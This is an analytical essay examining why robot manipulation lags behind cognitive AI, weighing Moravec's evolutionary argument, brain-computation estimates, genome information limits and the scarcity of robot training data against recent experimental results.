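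On this measure, robots have clearly narrowed the gap in a few jobs. Cognitive AI was already fast, and warehouse robots have gone from less than a tenth of human speed in 2015 to nearly matching it. But the robots that can do the widest range of unfamiliar tasks are among the slowest. AMP1 would need 44 seconds to put a cube and a banana in a bowl even without the reasoning that takes up most of its time, while π0.5 needs 26 seconds.

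Some of that reasoning is avoidable. Once AMP1 could keep notes from earlier attempts, it made about 35% fewer calls to the model. Bagherieh and colleagues suggest that it could also plan the next movement while carrying out the current one.

### Paid work

Companies already pay a lot for cognitive AI that works with little supervision. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. The public can use much the same models. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT, so even most people who work in AI know its robots only from videos.

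Robot sales can overstate progress in manipulation. Rivière and Denain put the warehouse robotics market at $10 billion to $15 billion a year, growing by 15% to 20%, and Amazon has more than a million robots, but most of these have little autonomy. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers bring in about another $10 billion, but they barely handle objects. Commercial use of robots that handle objects and decide their own movements is mostly limited to warehouse picking, unloading boxes, folding towels and a few factory jobs.

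Deployment also partly measures how easily a product spreads. A software company can give a new model to all its customers in a day. A Stretch costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, and somebody has to build it, deliver it and bring it to each container it unloads. Even if robots had matched cognitive AI in ability this year, they would still be far behind in paid work.

### The case that the gap is closing

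Robots have improved much faster since 2024 than in the decade before. In two years they went from folding laundry in familiar places to folding it with unfamiliar arms. Scientific American reported that robots completed Holson's household challenges within months.

Jang thinks the pace will last because so many companies have joined in. Strong companies, especially in China, are working on almost every combination of robot body, training data and model type. Any one of them may get stuck, but the field no longer depends on a particular breakthrough.

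The stronger argument is that robots and cognitive AI increasingly use the same models, so an improvement that a developer makes for programming or mathematics may also make robots better. Apple's results with Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5 show this effect clearly. Anthropic found something similar when general models supervised a VLA, approving or correcting the movements it proposed. With older models supervising, the VLA lost most of the ability it had alone. With the best recent ones, it kept most of that ability and did better on tasks it couldn't do alone. Its average performance was still somewhat worse than without supervision, so not every use of a general model helps yet.

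The first of these arguments compares robots only with their own past, so it doesn't show that they are catching up. Progress in robotics can speed up and still fall further behind if progress in cognitive AI is speeding up more. The shared models provide better evidence. If each new model improves robots as well as office work, ideas from cognitive AI no longer take years to reach robotics, which should shorten the lag.

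### The case that it is widening

In the same months, between late 2025 and late 2026, cognitive AI went from failing almost every freelance project on the Remote Labor Index to succeeding at two in five, and from handling half a day of software work to handling about a week of it. Robots still can't assemble a piece of furniture or cook a whole meal. Newman notes that nearly all the visible progress in AI has been in work done inside a computer. He also warns that a robot demonstration video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't do.

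Stanford University's AI Index covers both cognitive AI and robotics as of early 2026. AI agents failed in roughly one in three attempts (Stanford HAI, 2026), while robots failed at about 88% of household tasks (Ticong). The figures come from different tests, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

This argument relies heavily on the areas where cognitive AI is strongest. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers, and cautioned that progress in other work may not have sped up as much. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work that Epoch needed done, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. If cognitive AI is less capable in practice than its scores imply, its lead over robot manipulation is also smaller than they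 imply.

Measured as the difference between the two scores, the gap probably widened from 2024 to 2026. By that measure, it may soon appear to narrow only because test scores have a maximum. A model that scores 97.6% on a test has almost no room to improve, so robots will gain on it in points even if the model keeps getting better at everything the test leaves out.

Robot manipulation's lag behind cognitive AI has probably shortened in 2026 for picking, placing and pushing rigid objects. Within months, general models went from rarely to usually succeeding at these tasks, partly because of better measurements and controls. There is no comparable evidence for tying bags, inserting plugs and other work that depends on delicate contact.

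## Does the evolutionary age of motor skill explain the gap?

Moravec's own explanation was that evolution has had far longer to perfect movement than reasoning. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.
2. Natural selection improves skills slowly, so the brain is well organized for the old skills and poorly organized for the new one.
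3. The old skills are unconscious and nearly everyone has them, so people mistake them for simple ones.
4. A machine therefore has much more to match in perception and movement than in reasoning, even though reasoning feels harder.

Moravec added that people are not very good at reasoning in an absolute sense and had not noticed because they had no competition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) likewise calls the generality of human intelligence an illusion. People adapt very well to tasks that mattered for survival but badly to many others, including chess.

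The third premise explains why researchers were surprised, but not why movement is hard. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* uses it this way, blaming overoptimism about AI on people's ignorance of how complex their own thinking is. That ignorance did cause one practical problem, because engineers who programmed robots by hand had to write down rules that nobody consciously knows, such as how hard to squeeze a grape. Policies now learn such things from recordings, so this problem matters much less than it did in the 1980s.

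The step from the second premise to the conclusion is also questionable, because the time a skill took to evolve may be a poor measure of how much work it required. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, raised this objection in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He pointed out that evolution apparently spent most of its two billion years on very simple life, perhaps even on single cells that had not yet evolved sex. He also observed that engineers can use some designs that evolution cannot produce. Wheels are one example, and Moravec planned to put them on his first universal robots.

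### How much computing does a brain need?

If perception and movement are hard because they take so much processing, faster computers should eventually close the gap. Moravec tried to work out how fast they would have to be, starting with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibers leave it, each signaling edges or motion in one small patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect the same thing, so matching a retina would take

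1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) describes how his estimate rose tenfold with each new method. In the 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and circuits and got one trillion. He later scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got ten trillion, then switched to scaling by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

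Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Its chips did the equivalent of three trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of that estimate, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so a tenth or a hundredth would have seemed just as plausible. Moravec's comparisons with animals were just as uncertain. In 1991 he equated a billion calculations per second with the brain of a reptile, and in 2004 with the brain of a guppy.

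Hardware became cheap, but the expected robots did not follow. Grace (2015) calculated that, if Moravec's estimate was right, computing power equal to a human brain had been cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker since about 2009. She concluded that if hardware also mattered much more than software, the robot revolution would already have begun. McCarthy had warned in 1976 that existing AI ideas might not be enough even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, which now looks far too optimistic.

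### Erdil's revision

Erdil thinks Moravec's explanation captures something important but is inadequate, because basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He proposes that a skill should be hard to replicate in machines if it is old and if being better at it greatly helped animals to survive and reproduce. Perception and movement meet both conditions, but communication meets only the first, since an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species communicates badly.

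Reasoning is too new to meet the first condition. Erdil notes that even a highly valuable trait, such as antibiotic resistance in bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to spread through a laboratory population. A hundred thousand years is only about 4,000 human generations, which is little time for evolution to refine something as complicated as reasoning.

He then asks what the brain has that AI lacks. He estimates that the brain performs 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, or 10<sup>23</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> over the first billion seconds of life (about 30 years). By late 2024, the leading AI systems were already using more computation than this, and far more data than a person takes in. They would have been superhuman if their algorithms had been as good as the brain's. Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms, though only for some tasks.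 Many language models, for example, can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them, which no person can do.

This reasoning is stronger for language than for movement. Language models are trained on much more text than any person encounters, but π0 was trained on only about 10,000 hours of robot data, which is less time than a child has spent awake by age three. A robot's clumsiness could therefore come from too little data rather than from an algorithm worse than the brain's.

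Erdil also concedes that his account assumes evolution still had room to improve. If evolution found a nearly perfect way to walk in the first few million years, the next few hundred million would have added nothing for engineers to match.

Erdil's account suggests that we can estimate how much evolution has optimized a skill from how much people differ in it, because strong selection tends to remove differences. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. People also judge difficulty by comparing themselves with the best performers, so a skill feels easy when everyone is about equally good at it. Erdil expects AI to automate a task earlier if the best people are far better at it than the median person with the same amount of training.

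The condition about equal training is hard to satisfy, because everyone practices picking things up for thousands of hours in childhood and hardly anyone practices mathematics that much. People may be about equally good at picking up a cup mainly because they have all practiced so much. Erdil regards the measure as one signal among many, but Schaal's automation index assumed that it works.

### What a genome can hold

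Moravec wrote in 1988 that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode "a billion years of experience." The human genome is much too small to store that experience as a complete set of neural connections.

DNA has four letters, so each base pair carries two bits, and the three billion base pairs in the human genome carry 750 megabytes. Erdil puts the figure lower, at 400 megabytes, and notes that people share a significant part of it with plants, which have no nervous system. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and Erdil allows one byte for the strength of each. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) instead counts the information needed to specify where each connection goes. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits.

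| | What is counted for each synapse | Whole brain | Multiple of a 750-megabyte genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Its strength (8 bits) | 100 terabytes | About 130,000 |
| Zador | Its destination (37 bits) | About 460 terabytes | About 600,000 |

Moravec himself noticed the problem in 1998. He wrote that an insect's genome can specify every connection among its hundred thousand neurons, but the human genome cannot specify every connection in the human brain. He compared that brain to a block of marble that learning carves into shape.

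The genome must therefore contain rules for building a brain. A short rule can produce a large structure. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbors" is enough to wire a grid of any size. According to Erdil, evolution supplies the brain's architecture, its learning algorithm and some basic instincts, and each person learns the rest. On this view, evolution is more like designing a neural network and deciding how to train it than like training one.

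Zador starts from the same arithmetic but thinks that learning explains much less of what animals do. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by another mouse species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador argues that no learning algorithm could produce such skills so quickly, and that animals are born with highly structured brains, which let them do some things immediately and learn others quickly.

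In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small "genome" could produce a skilled network. They trained an ordinary neural network on a task, then trained a much smaller network, the genome, to generate its connections. After repeating this many times, they measured how well a newly generated network performed before any training. On handwritten digits, it got 94% right with a genome 322 times smaller than the network, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. On one video game, performance stayed nearly perfect when the genome was about 3,500 times smaller.

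They also tried a simulated cheetah that had to learn to run. With a genome about a fifth of the network's size, it ran well on its first attempt. It also ran normally, whereas cheetahs trained the ordinary way often learned to tumble along on their heads or glide on their backs, which earned as many points. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the cheetahs with a genome stumbled at first but adapted much faster than the others.

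A compression factor of 3,500 is far short of 130,000, though a brain doesn't have to be complete at birth. The experiment supports Zador by showing that compact rules can encode a working skill, including a way of moving. It doesn't show that human hand skills are innate, and some, such as tying a shoelace, have to be learned.

If Zador is right, comparing how fast robots and children learn is misleading, because a child inherits structure that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Training a robot has to replace both that evolution and the child's own learning. But a company needs to do this only once, because it can copy what one robot has learned to all the others, as Moravec pointed out. A long evolutionary history might therefore explain why the first dexterous robot takes so long to build, but it gives no reason to expect the second to take long.

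### Walking is older than pinching

If age makes a skill hard to reproduce, walking should be harder for robots than fine hand use. *Evolutionary and Developmental Modules* (Lacquaniti, Ivanenko and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence that the nervous system's control of locomotion goes back to the lamprey, a jawless fishlike animal that appeared about 560 million years ago. Walking itself may predate life on land. The little skate, a relative of sharks, "walks" on its pelvic fins, and *Little skate genome provides insights into genetic programs essential for limb-based locomotion* reports that it uses genetic programs similar to those of land vertebrates.

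Fine control of the fingers is much younger. Galagos are small primates whose brains probably resemble those of the first primates. When researchers electrically stimulated galagos' brains, they found few places that moved only the digits. *Movement representations in motor, somatosensory, and posterior parietal cortex* concludes that early primates probably grasped with all their digits at once, as marmosets and squirrel monkeys still do. Macaques, apes and humans can pinch something between the tips of the thumb and index finger while keeping the other fingers out of the way. *Evolution, biomechanics, and neurobiology converge to explain selective finger motor control* (Xu, Mawase and Schieber, 2024) notes that macaques can pick up a louse egg this way. This pinch is probably tens of millions of years old, not hundreds of millions.

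Yet robots got good at moving around before they got good at handling objects. Wheeled robots and drones were making deliveries while most manipulation was still confined to the laboratory. Wheels and propellers avoid the difficulties of walking, so humanoids are a better comparison. Google DeepMind's humanoid could already walk across a room, though with imperfect balance, when it was still failing in most attempts to screw in a light bulb.

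The table compares the two skills on five measures. The first three come from Moravec's and Erdil's evolutionary arguments.

| Measure | Walking | Fine hand use | Which should be harder for robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary age | Hundreds of millions of years | Probably tens of millions | Walking |
| Value for survival | High in most land animals | High in some primates | Walking, if either |
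| Variation between people | Small | Probably larger | Walking |
| Processing required | The spinal cord can produce the basic rhythm | Wide areas of the brain's motor cortex take part | Hand use |
| Error tolerated | Often several centimeters | Often a few millimeters | Hand use |

The evolutionary measures all count against age as the explanation. Moravec's argument about computing does better, because an old skill may need little processing. Lacquaniti and colleagues report that a mammal's lower spinal cord can produce nearly normal walking movements in the hind legs even when isolated from the brain. Newborn babies make stepping movements when held upright with their feet touching the ground, and so do babies born without most of their brain. Finger movements require more of the brain. Xu and colleagues explain that when a monkey moves any one finger, neurons become active across the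 same broad area of its motor cortex.

Moravec's own figures for robot vision correctly put following a road before finding objects in clutter. In 1998 he estimated that the first took about 100 million instructions per second and the second about ten billion. Computers were then doubling in speed every year, so he could have expected robots to gain the second ability about seven years after the first. But finding an object is only the first step in handling it, and robots still can't do much fine handling, even though computers now run far more than ten billion instructions per second.

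Tolerance for error, which Rivière and Denain used to explain why navigation is easier, accounts for the order without any reference to evolution.

### Could manipulation be older than it looks?

A defender of Moravec could reply that hands depend largely on old neural circuits. Lee, Frazel and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient somatosensory circuit architectures employ flexible molecular strategies*, found that the spinal circuits for touch have much the same basic layout in skates as in other vertebrates. The muscles of the hand also rely on an old pathway, found in many mammals, that carries signals from the brain through intermediate neurons in the spinal cord. Primates have also evolved a direct connection from the cortex to the neurons that drive the muscles, and neuroscientists long credited this newer connection with most of the control of skilled hands.

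Takei, Oya and Seki (2026), in *Primate dexterous hand movements are controlled by functionally distinct premotoneuronal systems*, compared the two pathways while macaques gripped an object between thumb and finger. On average, an old-pathway neuron contributed about four times as much as a new-pathway neuron to the activity of each muscle it drove (1.01% against 0.25%). Old-pathway neurons also tended to activate more muscles together. The researchers conclude that the old pathway produces the overall grip and the new one makes fine adjustments. They identified only 14 neurons in the old pathway, all from one monkey, and 19 in the new one. Because they compared single neurons, we can't tell from the results how much each pathway contributes in total.

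These findings weaken the contrast between walking as an old skill and hand use as a new one. But they suggest that robots have most trouble with the younger part of hand use. Closing a gripper around an unfamiliar object, which resembles the overall grip, worked in 96% of Google's trials in 2018, but robots are still bad at making fine adjustments with separate fingers.

The reply also makes it harder to separate manipulation from reasoning by age, since reasoning depends on old brain structures too. Zador points out that the basic organization of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, was already in place about 100 million years ago. He sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. If a skill is as old as its oldest components, manipulation and reasoning are both ancient, and age can't explain why reasoning was easier for machines.

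Another possible reply is that strong selection made up for the shorter time. In *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*, Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025) compared 95 living and extinct primate species and found that those with longer thumbs, relative to their fingers, tended to have larger brains. The relationship held even when they excluded humans and their extinct relatives. Thumb length was linked to the size of the neocortex but not the cerebellum, which is important for coordinating movement. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that skilled hands need a lot of brain to control them. Thumb length is only a rough guide to dexterity, though in a sample of 41 species it predicted how freely an animal could move a small object between thumb and index finger.

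This supports the idea that manipulation takes a lot of processing, but it doesn't show that selection for hand skill was stronger than selection for movement in general. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* (Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner, 2022) describes the need to move as the primary driver of the evolution of the vertebrate nervous system. By Erdil's two conditions, walking should still be harder to reproduce.

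### The hand is part of the skill

Evolution also shaped the hand, which Moravec's comparison of brains and computers leaves out. A human hand can move in about two dozen independent ways and has roughly 17,000 touch sensors, according to Newman. A few robot hands can move in as many as 27 ways, and some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip. But those sensors don't survive heavy use, and no robot hand combines the flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability of a human one.

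The proportions of this hand are probably older than humans. *The evolution of human and ape hand proportions* concludes that the length of our thumb relative to our fingers required little change after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The hand's muscles and tendons have changed more. In a macaque, one muscle bends the tips of the thumb and the fingers, so the thumb tip can't bend without moving some fingertips. Most people can bend the thumb tip alone because a separate muscle moves it.

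Human fingers aren't fully independent. Skin, tendons and nerves link them, so moving the ring finger also moves its neighbors a little. To move the index finger sideways, the brain must also tighten muscles that hold the thumb still. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is why the motor cortex has no separate region for each finger. The brain and the hand evolved together, and the brain's methods of control suit the human hand. An exact copy of those methods might work badly with a two-fingered gripper.

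Letting a person control a robot is one way to separate the effects of the hand from those of the brain. Physical Intelligence's operators had evolved human motor skill, but they still failed in about a fifth of their attempts to fold T-shirts with unfamiliar industrial arms. The machine was therefore responsible for much of the difficulty, though part of that may have come from the remote control, since the operators couldn't feel the cloth with their fingers.

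Better hands alone would not be enough, however. Simple grippers are good enough for inserting keys and moving rigid objects around a table, and specialized policies often failed at these tasks for other reasons. Grippers are more likely to be the obstacle in tasks that depend on fingers and touch, such as peeling an orange or buttoning a shirt.

### Is reasoning a separate skill?

Moravec's explanation also requires reasoning to be a distinct and fairly simple skill. Narayanan agrees that reasoning builds on what animal brains have learned over hundreds of millions of years. But he suspects there may be no separate skill of "abstract" reasoning that a machine could learn without that foundation.

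Moravec's own words give some support to this doubt. In 1988 he wrote that reasoning works only because much older knowledge about sensing and moving supports it, and also that abstract thought is not intrinsically very difficult. If reasoning depends on that older knowledge, a machine would have to acquire the knowledge first, so reasoning well would be at least as hard. The two statements are compatible only for problems from which somebody has already removed the physical detail, such as chess.

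Some evidence suggests that the brain doesn't entirely separate thinking from movement. *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex* describes a network that links planning with movement and lies between the areas that control the foot, hand and mouth. But the arrangement that evolved in the brain may not be the only one that works.

Zador expected AI to develop in the same order as evolution. In 2019 he wrote that AI was still far from matching a mouse, and that human intelligence might be only a small step beyond that level. Moravec likewise expected robots to acquire the abilities of reptiles, mammals and primates before they could reason like people. Instead, language models learned to prove difficult theorems without first learning to move like a mouse, which counts against the idea that reasoning requires a body or an animal's motor skills.

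It doesn't prove that reasoning is separate from knowledge of the physical world, because these models may have absorbed much of that knowledge from text and images. Apple's results with AMP1 suggest that they did, since purely abstract reasoning would hardly have helped in working out how to pick up a flat book.

Narayanan therefore seems right that the boundary between reasoning and physical skill is blurred, but AI did not have to repeat evolution to cross it. People have written a great deal about where objects are and what happens when someone pushes them, but much less about how to adjust their fingertips as a plug slides into a socket, because, as Moravec observed, they do it without thinking.

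## Does the scarcity of training data explain the gap?

Physical Intelligence thinks this lack of written knowledge explains the whole paradox. AI learns best where it has plenty of data, and people have posted many proofs, arguments and programs on the web but very little about how to move a hand. Images from the web help less than one might expect, because models learn from them mostly through captions and labels, which also contain only what people can easily say. Where data is missing, engineers have to program the skill themselves, which the company argues doesn't work well.

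On this account, movement is not inherently harder to learn than reasoning. Robots should keep improving as developers give them more recordings of movement, and they should do badly at whatever those recordings leave out.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the size of the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a modern vision and language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings.

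Text alone is enough to produce a figure of this size. Suppose a language model trains on 15 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words into which it splits text. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words. People read about 238 words a minute, so reading them all would take

11.25 trillion ÷ 238 ÷ 60 ≈ 790 million hours,

or about 90,000 years without a break.

The answer depends heavily on how much text one thinks a robot's data has to match. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a thought experiment about closing the gap, sets a target of 2 trillion tokens, or only about 12,000 years of reading by the same arithmetic.

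Goldberg said that, at current rates of data collection, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. This assumes that the world keeps recording one year of data per year, which stopped being true almost immediately. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that by November 2025 the company was collecting 10,000 hours a week, which is more than a year of data every week. At that rate, it would need about 1,500 years to match the text used to train language models, but only about eleven if the rate doubled every year.

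Goldberg doubted that video or simulation could make up for the scarcity of training data. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but recovering the exact position of somebody's fingers from a flat image is very hard. Simulators can generate unlimited practice, and robots that walk or fly learn well from it. But manipulation depends on friction and tiny deformations that simulators get wrong, and an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

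He recommended using conventional engineering to get robots working at particular jobs, where they could collect data. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, had already gathered 22 years of data from package-sorting robots. That is about twenty times as much as the dataset in his comparison, but it has not produced a general-purpose robot, presumably because nearly all of it shows the same job.

### What is an hour of data worth?

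By September 2026, companies had far more recordings, though mostly of people. The table compares Jang's rough orders of magnitude with the 790 million hours of reading calculated above.

| What the recordings show | Hours | Years of nonstop recording | How many times larger the text is |
|---|---|---|---|
| People doing tasks, from their own viewpoint | 1 to 9 million | 110 to 1,000 | 90 to 800 |
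| People using hand-held grippers | 100,000 to 900,000 | 11 to 100 | 900 to 8,000 |
| Robots under teleoperation | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1 to 10 | 9,000 to 80,000 |

A hand-held gripper has two jaws like a robot's and tracks its own movement, so a person can use it to record motions that suit a robot without having a robot present. For their best demonstrations, companies add a few hours of recordings from the specific robot being shown.

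The gap is therefore a few hundredfold if recordings of people count, and nearly as wide as Goldberg said if they don't. Jang thinks they do count. He used to believe that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. He changed his mind when it turned out that a policy could learn broadly from one kind of data and then need only a little data from the robot it would control.

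Hours are a crude measure for comparing text with video, because human reading speed has no bearing on how much a computer learns from a page. A person reads about 14,000 words in an hour. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames, and a policy that learns to predict both wrists and every finger joint may have to match 56 numbers per frame, or about six million an hour. Most of those numbers are nearly the same as in the previous frame, because a hand barely moves in a thirtieth of a second.

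Robots might need less data than language models, since a policy built on a vision-language model can already recognize a saucepan and only has to learn how to handle it. But they might need more, because a recording of a human hand is a poor guide for a two-fingered gripper, whereas any language model can train on the same text.

In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg said that he expects robots to need much more data and that no robot could change a light bulb. Ten months later, Gemini Robotics 2 could sometimes screw one in, presumably without tens of thousands of years of robot data. The 100,000-year figure illustrates the shortage well, but it is not a sound basis for a forecast.

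### Does more data make robots better?

A better test of the data explanation is to vary the amount of data. Suitable video was scarce until recently. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) described what was then the largest collection of skilled hand movements, 829 hours of video that Apple had recorded with its headsets.

Nine months later, *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026) used 20,854 hours of egocentric video, including Apple's. The researchers, mostly at NVIDIA, used software to estimate the positions of the camera wearer's wrists and finger joints in each frame, and converted these into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. A VLA learned to predict them, then trained on robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task, of five tasks: rolling up a shirt, separating one card from a deck, picking up fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and transferring liquid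 with a syringe.

To isolate the effect of the video, Zheng and colleagues trained versions of the policy on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of it and gave them all the same robot demonstrations. The average task-completion score, which includes partial credit, rose from 0.30 to 0.71, or by nearly 0.1 each time the amount of video doubled. The policy improved even though the tracking was noisy, a problem Goldberg had expected to make video unreliable for training.

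Its error in predicting hand movements in unfamiliar video fell just as steadily, following the formula

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(*D*),

where *L* is the average squared error. Zheng and colleagues define *D* as the number of hours, but the error would then be negative at 20,000 hours, so *D* must be in thousands. On that reading, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to about 0.015 at 20,000. It would reach zero at around 3 million hours, which is impossible, so the improvement has to slow down before then. By Jang's figures, some companies may already have that much video.

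A small amount of robot data also helped a lot. Zheng and colleagues used the same cameras to record 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks. After training on both the video and these matched recordings, the policy could learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles. Versions trained without either the video or the matched recordings failed.

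In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller amounts of video. They further trained Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model on robot data for a familiar task and human video of a new variation. In one case, the robot data showed eggs being placed in cartons, and only the human video showed them being sorted by color. The human video for all four tasks totaled 14 hours.

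| New variation | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in an unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing unfamiliar objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by color | 57% | 78% |

The first two rows give success rates, and the others give the share of objects that the robot put in the right place.

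The human video helped only because π0.5 had already learned from varied robot data. When Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with policies that had little or no such training, the video brought no benefit. The gains became substantial once the policy had trained on about three-quarters of the available variety, and were larger when its training included other types of robot. On the table-clearing task, the policy scored 65% with data from the same robot and 25% with human video.

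NVIDIA's policy seems to contradict this, because it benefited from human video without any large robot dataset. But it used more than a thousand times as much video, so enough human video may substitute for varied robot data.

### The largest experiment

Generalist AI has reported the biggest effect so far. It pretrained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of recordings and GEN-1, released in April 2026, on more than half a million. The recordings came from people wearing low-cost devices as they worked. The company then adapted GEN-1 to each task with about one hour of robot data.

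| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The "no pretraining" column gives results for a version of GEN-0 trained only on data for the task. Pretraining raised the average success rate from 19% to 64%, which is strong evidence that data matters. The further rise to 99% is weaker evidence about data, because Generalist AI also improved the algorithms, added reinforcement learning and changed how the model runs. The company chose these tasks itself and acknowledges that some tasks it tried fell short of 99%.

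GEN-0's prediction error followed a power law, falling by the same percentage with each doubling of the data, but only in large models. Models with about a billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, soon stopped improving, while those with seven billion continued to improve. Researchers had seen language models stall in the same way, but at around 10 million parameters. Generalist AI interprets this difference as support for Moravec's idea that physical skill requires more computation than reasoning does. One company's experiments are limited evidence for such a broad claim, especially as nobody has shown that the language and robot datasets were equally demanding.

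Generalist AI also announced that robotics was no longer limited by data, but its larger models were still improving with more data, which suggests that the limit remained.

### Variety and precision

*Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, reports that controlled experiments of this kind are still rare. It cites an analysis of 327 papers which found that performance generally improves as a power law in data, model size and computation, and improves faster for robots than for language tasks. If so, robots may need less data than language models to make the same progress.

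The review also describes a study by Lin and colleagues, who collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran over 15,000 tests on real robots. The policies did better in new places and with new objects as the training data covered more of each, and the improvement again roughly followed a power law. Extra demonstrations in places already covered soon stopped helping. This would explain why Ambi's robots did not learn to do other things from 22 years of package sorting. It also means that total hours are a poor measure of scarcity, because a thousand hours of data from one kitchen are far less useful than the same amount spread across a thousand kitchens.

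Some tasks also need much more data than others. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) measured how many demonstrations a policy needed to insert a peg, stack a block and roll a ball as the tolerance for error shrank. The results fit the formula

log(*N*) = *a* / (*P* − *c*) + *b*,

where *N* is the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate, *P* is the tolerance, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. As *P* approaches *c*, the amount of data needed grows explosively. Suppose *b* is zero and a task takes 100 demonstrations. Halving the distance between *P* and *c* doubles the logarithm, so the task then takes 10,000. Halving it again takes 100 million.

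The formula comes from only three tasks, and computer programs generated the demonstrations. If it holds more widely, it connects the shortage of data with the small tolerance for error that makes handling objects harder than moving around. A dataset large enough for putting a cup on a shelf could be far too small for pushing a plug into a socket.

### A child needs far less

The scarcity of training data doesn't easily explain the gap, because children don't need much data. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has about 4,400 waking hours a year, so a five-year-old has been awake for about 22,000 hours, roughly the length of NVIDIA's dataset. At that rate, a child would need more than a century to reach Generalist AI's half a million hours. Yet an ordinary five-year-old can pull on socks, open a lunch box and build a tower in a house they have never visited, and no robot has such general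 skill.

An hour of a child's experience is probably better training data than an hour of video. Children choose what to try, feel what happens and try again, while a policy that learns from video gets only a record of what somebody else did. Children also inherit brains that evolution has shaped for this kind of learning, as Zador emphasizes.

These points don't fully explain how an adult can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, an example the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Humans did not evolve to use such an arm, and the operator often can't feel what it touches. Operators do have decades of experience with objects, but robots trained on millions of hours of recordings are still not nearly as adaptable.

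Patel concludes that AI learns far less efficiently than people, including in language. By his estimate, a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood. The leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as much. Larger models learn more from the same data, but Patel calculates from a published scaling law that even an infinitely large one would need about a tenth as much data as current models to perform equally well.

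Despite this inefficiency, scarce data can still explain why machines mastered language before manipulation. Language models also learn inefficiently, but the web supplied them with trillions of words, and robots have no comparable supply. Scarcity can't explain why a child needs so little data, however. Researchers could therefore close the gap either by collecting more robot data or by making robots learn more efficiently. A robot that learned as efficiently as a child might manage with the data that already exists.

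### Robots that had no demonstrations

The data explanation also implies that a model that has never learned from robots should do badly at physical tasks. Physical Intelligence's household tests supported this, because an ordinary vision and language model completed none of the tasks even after extra training. Apple's AMP1 is harder to reconcile with the explanation, because it moved rigid objects around a table without any demonstrations and did so better than policies trained on large robot datasets.

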